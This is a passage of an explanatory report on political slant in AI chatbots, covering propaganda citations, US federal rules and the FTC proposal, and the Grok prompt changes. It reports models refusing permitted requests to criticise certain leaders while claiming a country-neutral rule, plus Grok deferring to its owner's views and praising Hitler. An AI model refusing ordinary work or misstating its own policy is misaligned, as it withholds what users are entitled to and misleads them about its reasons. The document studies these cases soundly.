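OpenAI replied that the model tested was retired and available only through its developer interface, not in ChatGPT. The interface can affect results. When FDD repeated its own questions through developer interfaces, the models cited Pravda about a fifth as often as they had in the ordinary chat products.

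Chatbots may still handle foreign propaganda better than older search tools. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested both on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results, which people see without choosing to use a chatbot, did worse.

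### Repeating, rebutting and citing as evidence

An answer that links to a state source may use it in very different ways. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged across all of these:

- Some stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.
- Some attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry without comment.
- Some attributed it and warned that Russian claims of this kind are sometimes exaggerated.
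- Some found no evidence that Russia had taken the village.

A link to the ministry's statement is misleading in the first case but useful in the third, where it lets readers see what the ministry said. The second case is harder to judge because every word of the answer may be accurate, yet it presents a party to the war as an ordinary witness.

Audits that count only links group answers that use a source to support a false claim with answers that warn readers about the claim. In the research note, four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned readers that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, and a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". The Demos failure rate also depends on how answers are classified. It is 16.6 per cent if only answers that served the propaganda count as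 failures, and 47.5 per cent if answers that left out the sanctions count too.

Three AI tools treated state-linked sources differently in their answers about a petition in Taiwan against President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek relied on Sputnik's Mandarin site for the false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed, according to NewsGuard. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

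### Does web search make answers more or less slanted?

Web search can fill a gap in a model's training with an accurate article. But it can also cause a model that was trained on correct information to repeat a rumour from a data void, a topic with little reliable coverage online.

The evidence from existing tools is indirect. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false news claims twice as often in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit as in its August 2024 audit. Between the audits, developers gave chatbots access to the web and also made them refuse fewer questions. A model that stops refusing will make more mistakes even if its sources stay the same, so the increase cannot be attributed to search alone. According to The Decoder, Perplexity went from debunking every false claim to repeating almost half of them. It already searched the web in 2024,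 so new web access cannot explain that change, though worse search results might.

GDI gave Claude a list of 191 suspect sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with and without the list. The sites appeared in 30 of the answers without the list and in one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13. Other websites may have carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to prove that exclusion has no effect.

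These tests cover false claims, which are only one part of political slant. To measure how search affects slant, researchers would have to ask the same model the same contested questions with search on and off, and compare the framing, omissions and errors in its answers.

### How far links protect the reader

Links can show readers that a claim comes from a state outlet, but according to GDI, 60 per cent of searches end without a click.

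The list of links can also be incomplete. Claude searched the web in two ways during GDI's test, and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to work out from the answers which sources it had used. In other cases the linked articles don't match the answer. ChatGPT's answer to FDD stated that Israel controlled more than 50 per cent of Gaza, but linked to articles that put the figure at 70 and 81 per cent. FDD concludes that a reader who follows the links may find more partisan material than the answer contained.

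A familiar or neutral-looking web address can hide a state source. ISD found that ChatGPT, answering questions in German, Italian and Spanish, cited an RT article through an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it. The material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice reached the Demos researchers through 437 different links, which made one source look like many. Models do not reliably spot connections to a state. Claude missed Iran's Press TV when FDD asked it to pick out the state-aligned outlets in a list.

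If a government has had a report removed from the search index, or a newspaper has blocked crawlers from it, even a careful reader has to search again with different words, in another language or on another search engine to find it.

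## What do democratic governments demand of model developers?

A company in the United States can offer a chatbot to the public without federal approval, and no federal rule lists political answers that the chatbot must avoid. But the government can set conditions on the AI services it buys, and it can punish companies that deceive their customers. The Trump administration has set such conditions since 2025. In July 2026 it proposed punishing companies for deception if their models have hidden political aims.

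### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a term for policies meant to help groups that have faced discrimination. The order cites one unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups.

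Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

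The exception for judgements that users can see lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

The neutrality principle is less neutral than its name suggests, because DEI is the only dogma it mentions. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. If a civil servant asks a model why Black Americans own homes at a lower rate than white Americans, a fair answer would include discrimination among the possible causes, since researchers disagree about how much of the gap it explains. The order does not forbid that answer, but a vendor afraid of losing a contract might train the model to leave discrimination out. Chinese developers have a similar incentive to be overcautious.

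### What a vendor must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

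- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, such as an email inbox.

Large developers commonly publish the first three already, and none of the four would necessarily reveal a political slant. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about:

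- the system prompt, especially its instructions for questions where information is contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answers that filters block
- training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government
- the vendor's own tests for bias, including their methods, and in some cases comparisons between languages
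- changes that a reseller has made to another company's model.

A vendor that had adapted its model to China's rules or to the law of a US state would have to disclose this to an agency that asked. Comparisons between languages could reveal gaps like those that Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers. But the guidance does not require anyone to publish what vendors tell the agency.

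Contracts should make compliance with the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The guidance sets no test questions or pass mark, so an American vendor cannot tell from it how many slanted answers would break its contract. China's standard, by contrast, gives developers numerical targets.

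### What agencies have done since

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, contains a binding clause for new contracts. Under this clause, a model's default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The letter's definitions include the order's exception for judgements that users can readily see, but the clause omits it. A vendor that openly declared a slant might therefore still break the contract.

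The contractor must test the model for bias and check each year that it still complies. Where feasible, the tests must use pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side. If the department finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost, if necessary by changing the model. A contractor that fails to do so in time can lose payment or the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors, but for now it excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

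Under the duty to correct bias, officials can change how a model responds by judging an answer to be biased. If the company edits only the system prompt of the federal version, other users' answers will stay the same, but if it retrains its main model, everyone's answers may change.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, is preparing a clause for wider use. It released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and revised it in June after strong objections from industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision limits what a vendor pays for removing a model and requires written notice and a chance to correct faults before termination. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, objects that the clause still departs from normal commercial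 practice. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the revised clause as a proposal, which would bind contractors only once GSA finalised it.

### The theory that hidden steering deceives consumers

These contract terms bind only companies that supply the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy that would cover any company that markets an AI system to consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it might apply this ban to companies that distort answers "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives".

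Two law firms' analyses, Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and one by Steptoe, explain the reasoning:

1. AI companies advertise, directly or by implication, that their systems give the best answers the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy and for whatever goal they have set it.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without telling consumers misleads them.
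4. The deception breaks the law if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or buy.

If a developer advertised reliable answers but secretly trained its chatbot to say that voter identification laws always reduce turnout, this would probably be deceptive under the FTC's theory, whether the developer acted from political conviction, under public pressure or to comply with a state law. The theory would in principle also cover a chatbot that presented a foreign government's position without telling users it was doing so. It would not cover hallucinations, the false statements that result only from the technology's limits.

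A company could defend itself by showing that it had told users about the steering. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice might not be either if later advertising contradicted it.

The FTC gives little guidance on how to word a notice. A notice that a chatbot favours progressive answers would presumably be clear, but many design choices are harder to describe. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance. Some compromises would therefore not need a warning, but the proposal does not clearly define which ones.

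The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. At the end of August 2026, its official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and there is no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would have limited legal force. BCLP (2026), another law firm, describes policy statements as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC would still have to prove its theory in individual cases.

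### The conflict with Colorado

The proposal is also part of a campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", and singled out Colorado.

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of AI systems to take steps against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It was not aimed at what chatbots say about wars or elections. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

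The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional right to equal protection. It said the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Colorado has since replaced the law. Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the new version applies existing federal and state civil rights laws to AI systems. The FTC still objects because a developer might be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, and might alter the model's outputs to avoid that risk.

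The dispute depends partly on whether the unaltered output is accurate. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the developer adjusts it to narrow a gap between men and women. The FTC might argue that the developer has put another goal ahead of finding the best applicant. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) points to a LinkedIn system that recommended men more often because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Adjusting such a system could make it more accurate as well as fairer.

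The FTC's claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is weak. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, observes that a company could obey both laws by disclosing how it complies with Colorado's. The remaining argument is that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of federal law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this kind of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was a lawyer for the state of Virginia.

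The proposal may still influence companies without changing the law. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told News From The States that its real effect is "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

### Who decides what is accurate?

Supporters of the two federal measures can point out that users cannot inspect a chatbot's training and often trust its answers. The FTC cites one developer's finding that, more than 90 per cent of the time, consumers accept answers without further checking. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical information.

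The case for the purchasing rules is simpler. Any customer may choose what to buy, and taxpayers of all parties pay for the government's models. The 2025 order also advises the government to be cautious about regulating how privately sold models work. The FTC's proposal, made a year later, is hard to reconcile with that advice.

Critics object that officials would decide which views count as accurate. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

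Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, arguing that it applies to what companies claim about their models, not to what the models tell users. A company could build a progressive or conservative chatbot as long as it did not imply that the chatbot had no slant. The FTC might then prove deception by pointing to a hidden instruction, without ruling on whether any answer was true.

This reading answers only part of the objection. The FTC assumes that AI companies in general promise answers free of ideology, so any company that makes a contested design choice without a prominent warning is at risk. Officials also need some idea of the undistorted answer before they can call an answer distorted. If studies disagree about the effect of voter identification laws, a developer that trains its model to describe the effect as small might be promoting an ideology or summarising the evidence as it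 sees it.

The IAPP asks whether accuracy should mean that a model reflects its training data or that it reflects reality. In the experiment with scripted Chinese news, the retrained Llama model called China a democracy, which would count as accurate under the first definition but not the second.

### Free-speech limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects private speech from government control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to promote or remove as expression, and rejected the idea that a government may override those choices to balance public debate. The ACLU argues that AI developers make similar editorial choices when they decide which subjects a model will discuss and which sources it should rely on.

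In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC identifies no deceived consumer or false advertisement. Fentonmiller also cites a Supreme Court decision that gave video games full First Amendment protection even though companies sell them for profit.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it would act only against misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing when a company has made a specific false promise, such as that its chatbot has no political instructions, but less so when the FTC infers the promise from general advertising about helpfulness.

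Courts might reject a requirement that developers disclose a model's political slant. The ACLU cites court decisions against laws that made companies state their policies on politically controversial subjects. But courts do allow some requirements for plain factual notices in advertising, so the result could depend on whether a statement about a model's slant counts as plain fact.

Courts have not settled when a model's answer is the developer's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a feed counts as the platform's speech if it only gives users what they seem to want, without any standards for content. By analogy, a developer that trains a model on written political guidelines has a stronger claim to be acting as an editor than one that trains it only to please users.

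The federal government's positions are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI and the Justice Department accused Colorado of violating developers' free speech by imposing "state-enforced orthodoxy". If training a model is protected speech when Colorado regulates it, the FTC needs to explain why its own proposal is different. It might do so by distinguishing deceptive advertising from editorial choice, but only if it keeps to that distinction.

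Purchasing rules are easier to defend in court, though they have limits too. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it reached beyond the work the government was funding. The government can therefore probably demand neutral answers from the models it uses, but it would find it harder to defend requiring a vendor to give the same answers to everyone else. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

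### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much pressure a government can exert as a customer, although the dispute was about how Claude could be used, not how it answers questions on contested topics. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

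Courts reached conflicting conclusions about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

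The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Most developers that supply a hosted model have that ability, so the government might make the same argument against another company that refused its terms.

### A case from India

In February 2024, a user published a reply from Google's Gemini to the question of whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The reply was that some experts described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister in Modi's government, responded by publicly accusing Google of breaking Indian law.

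In an advisory on 1 March, India's information technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. Technology companies and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry issued a new version that replaced the permission requirement with a request for warning labels. Google also restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India that month, but it was introducing similar limits in other countries, so the government's criticism may not have been the cause.

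### How these measures differ from prior approval

The table compares the two US measures with China's approval system.

| | China's prior approval | US purchasing rules | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public services that could influence opinion | Models that federal agencies buy | Companies that market AI to consumers |
| Coercion | No launch without approval, and penalties afterwards | Loss of payment or a contract | Legal action over undisclosed steering |
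| Publicity | Public standards, but secret test questions and assessments | Public rules, but disclosures go to the agency | Public proposal and comments |
| Court review | Courts under Communist Party leadership | Companies can sue in independent courts | The FTC must defend a contested case in court |
| Freedom to decline | A company must stay out of the public market | A company can sell to other customers | A company can keep a slant if it discloses it |

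The American measures leave companies much more freedom than China's rules, which prevent a developer from offering a chatbot to the public if it rejects the official account of Tiananmen Square. A developer can reject the US government's idea of neutrality and still release its chatbot to the public. But declining a federal contract is costly for a company that depends on government work, and the Anthropic case shows that a dispute can have consequences beyond the lost sale.

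Independent courts protect a developer only if it is willing to challenge a government's demand in court. A lawsuit can take years, while a developer can edit a system prompt in minutes. If the developer quietly changes its model to avoid a dispute, no judge reviews the demand, and users may never learn of the change.

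## What is known about political steering in commercial models whose makers disclose little?

Large commercial developers publish some of the rules they give their models but much less about how they train them. Evidence of political steering therefore comes mainly from tests of finished models and from a few cases where a hidden instruction became public.

### What companies publish and withhold

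OpenAI's fullest public document is the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by using selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial subjects. On most moral questions the model should give context without taking a side, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

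One of OpenAI's examples is a question about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the protests, the massacre, and China's continuing censorship of the subject. OpenAI rejects both an outright refusal and a deflection about the square's monuments and national celebrations.

The rule behind this example is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Model Spec. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override it and can tell the model to argue one side of an issue such as affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the product's users may not know the business has done this.

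OpenAI makes stronger promises about ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the chatbot's objectivity. It also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. But its limits on adapting ChatGPT to particular places have an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI could therefore obey a law that required a slanted answer without breaking its own rules, as long as it disclosed the change.

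Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists similar aims. Claude should use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic rewards the model in training for answers that fit written character traits. These include answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

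The other three companies have published less on the subject:

| Company | Public position on political topics | System prompt published? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, with no topic off limits | No |
| Anthropic | Balanced information and no unsolicited opinions | Yes |
| Google | General AI principles that mention human rights, but no announced equivalent of Anthropic's training | No |
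| Meta | A suggested prompt for Llama 4 that tells the model not to refuse political requests | For Llama 4 |
| xAI | A usage policy that aims to "maximize" users' control | Yes, since May 2025 |

None of the five companies publishes its complete training data, its full instructions to the people who rate answers, or the detailed rules of its filters. OpenAI says the Model Spec does not cover its whole training process or every internal policy. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, but it can report only the departures it finds.

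Companies can also change their publicly stated aims. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that OpenAI deleted a phrase about political neutrality from a policy paper in January 2025. A spokesperson said objectivity was still a core principle.

Information about government requests is the most important evidence missing for judging state influence. Google, Meta and X publish information about governments' requests to remove online content. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to do the same for requests that affect a model's answers, at every stage from training to deployment. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether a government asked a company to change its model's answers.

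### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models avoid criticising governments that punish criticism. The test covered ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or do not enforce them.

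The testers, working in English from an Australian internet address, asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The targets in each jurisdiction were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. The testers repeated each request five times. They counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal because they had asked for criticism.

On average, the models refused 34 per cent of these requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 per cent about the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45 per cent for China. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones. The odds were clearly higher for restrictive jurisdictions, but the confidence interval runs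 from 2.75 to 27, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Two of the ten models were DeepSeek's, and China's rules apply to their maker. They do not explain the gap, because without them the averages would still be about 34 and 16 per cent. The differences between individual models are much larger:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
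| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google's two models behaved very differently, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated both groups of jurisdictions alike.

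### Rules that applied to some leaders only

Some models cited a general policy against criticising leaders but applied it only to some leaders. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan, it said its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The table shows how many out of five requested flyers three models refused to write.

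| Target | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
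| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not reported | 5 | 5 |

Speech laws do not fully predict these results. Turkey punishes insults to its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against him. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive jurisdictions. Claude may have learned to treat subjects connected with China as sensitive, although the Oversight Board did not test this. The Board's Taiwan figures for several other companies' models are unreliable. For example, Gemini 3 Flash has a refusal rate of 25 per cent for Taiwan in one table, but according to the text it refused no requests.

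Anthropic had scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 per cent for political even-handedness a few months earlier. The two results are compatible because Anthropic mostly compared how the model treated opposing sides in American politics, and a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike can still treat Trump and Xi differently.

### Opinions about governments

The Oversight Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or government had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The models refused to answer 41 per cent of these questions for each group of jurisdictions. They also refused more than 90 per cent of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities, with little difference between the groups.

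When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Concern about the user's safety seems to explain much of the second result. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 57 per cent included reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers for permissive jurisdictions.

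Models that rarely refuse influenced these averages most. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable to China's leadership in all 60 of its answers about the country. Grok 4 Fast was negative about both countries' leaders in almost all its answers, with only 2 per cent favourable for China and 3 per cent for the United States.

### Limits of the test and the companies' response

The 34 and 14 per cent come from only two prompts, both writing tasks. A model that refuses to write a flyer against Xi might still answer a factual question about his record accurately, so the figures cannot be used to predict what an AI search tool would answer. The Oversight Board tested the models through developer interfaces. It switched off the hosting companies' extra filters and used its own system prompt, which told the model to follow the user's instructions exactly. People who use the ordinary chatbots may get different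 answers.

The Australian address is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model normally sees only the text of a request, not the address it came from, and the flyer request mentioned a protest in a country such as Thailand. The model could have assumed that the user was there and refused for the user's safety. This would fit with the fact that most models refused flyers more often than limericks. But whatever the reason, a refusal would have the same effect on someone planning a lawful protest in Brisbane.

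Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that separate trustees manage. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research, and it commissioned an independent review from Duco Advisors, a consulting firm. There is no sign that the Board favoured Meta, whose model was among those with a large gap.

Osmonbekov's *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the study and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply to questions. Three months before the study came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that outside organisations were reviewing how its models handle free expression.

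Oversight Board members emphasize different things in the findings. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) quotes co-chair Paolo Carozza describing "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor suggests that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

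### Grok's changing instructions

The clearest cases of someone inside a company changing a chatbot's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. Grok answers questions in its own app and on Musk's social network X.

In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its instructions, which included a line to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line was real. He said an employee had added it without approval and the company had removed it.

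On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted the claim that white farmers there face genocide. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of changes to them and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

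In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompts that it should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Days later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed a faulty update outside the language model that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The company had deliberately made Grok more provocative, but there is no evidence that it wanted it to praise Hitler.

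Also in July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before it answered questions about Israel and the Palestinians. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in the system prompt that required it. xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk might think. A model can therefore defer to its owner's politics without an instruction to do so. xAI then told Grok to rely on its independent analysis instead.

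The best evidence of a lasting change is a New York Times analysis from September 2025, which compared Grok's answers to political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, though some had moved to the left. In one case, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low birth rates.

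Later tests do not show Grok protecting Trump from criticism. In March 2026, Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers the Oversight Board requested, including those against Trump. But the Board bypassed xAI's system prompt, where most of the documented changes had occurred. Published prompts also do not show changes made in training.

### Google's limits on election answers

Google's restriction on election answers in India was part of a policy it announced in December 2023 and extended to many countries in 2024. When users asked Gemini about candidates or parties, it suggested they try Google Search. Google said it was being cautious about an important subject. In March 2025, after the main elections of 2024, the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini still sometimes declined to name the sitting US president and vice-president.

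Such a restriction treats rival candidates alike, but it also withholds facts that nobody seriously disputes. Google at least told users in its announcement why the answers were missing. For the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic kept Claude's answers to questions about matters such as registration or polling places and added a banner directing voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service.

### Which explanations have direct evidence?

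The Grok cases are the best evidence that an owner's preferences can influence a model's political answers. Musk criticised particular answers in public, his company changed Grok's instructions, and later answers differed. xAI blamed the February and May changes on people acting without approval, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered either one. Those two cases still show how easily one employee could change the political answers of a widely used chatbot.

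Direct evidence also shows that companies worry about legal risk. OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of its Model Spec, and all six companies in the Oversight Board's study tell users not to break local laws. But no published document links this caution to a model's refusal to criticise Xi or the Thai king.

The Oversight Board, which measured refusals to write criticism, suspects that weak patterns come from training data and more consistent behaviour from post-training. The retraining of Llama 2, described earlier, gives some experimental support for training data as a cause, but it concerned descriptions of China rather than refusals.

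No direct evidence shows that market access caused the Board's results. A company might avoid offending a government whose citizens it hopes to serve. This could apply to Saudi Arabia or Thailand, but it poorly explains Claude's refusals about Xi, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China.

Governments do pressure developers, as the American purchasing rules and India's 2024 advisory show. There is no documented case, however, of a Western developer changing its model to give a particular answer that a government had privately requested. Calvert contrasts the Board's measurements with the FTC's proposal on hidden ideological aims, in which all but one of the examples are hypothetical. But the Board's measurements do not reveal anyone's aims either.

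### How the two kinds of model differ

State-aligned models and opaque commercial models differ more in who sets the limits, and whether other developers can set different ones, than in how much outsiders can see.

| | State-aligned models, chiefly China's | Commercially opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | To keep answers within the state's political limits, alongside other safety aims | Usually to be helpful and balanced |
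| Visible rules | Public laws, risk categories and pass rates, but secret keyword lists and test questions | Some behaviour documents and system prompts, but undisclosed training data, rater instructions and filters |
| Enforcement | The regulator can block a launch, order corrections or suspend a service | The company enforces its own rules, subject to contracts, general law and public criticism |
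| Uniformity across providers | The same limits for every public service, though refusal rates and framing vary | No common political line, with refusals about restrictive jurisdictions ranging from none to more than half |
| Choice of another model | Inside mainland China, the legal alternatives follow the same rules | Users can switch to a provider with different rules |

An American who cannot get Claude to write a flyer against Xi can ask Grok instead. Switching models helps less when a model leaves something out, because the user has no reason to look elsewhere. Many people also use AI through a writing program or an employer's software, where another company has chosen the model and may not reveal which one.

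## How can political bias be measured when nobody agrees on a neutral answer?

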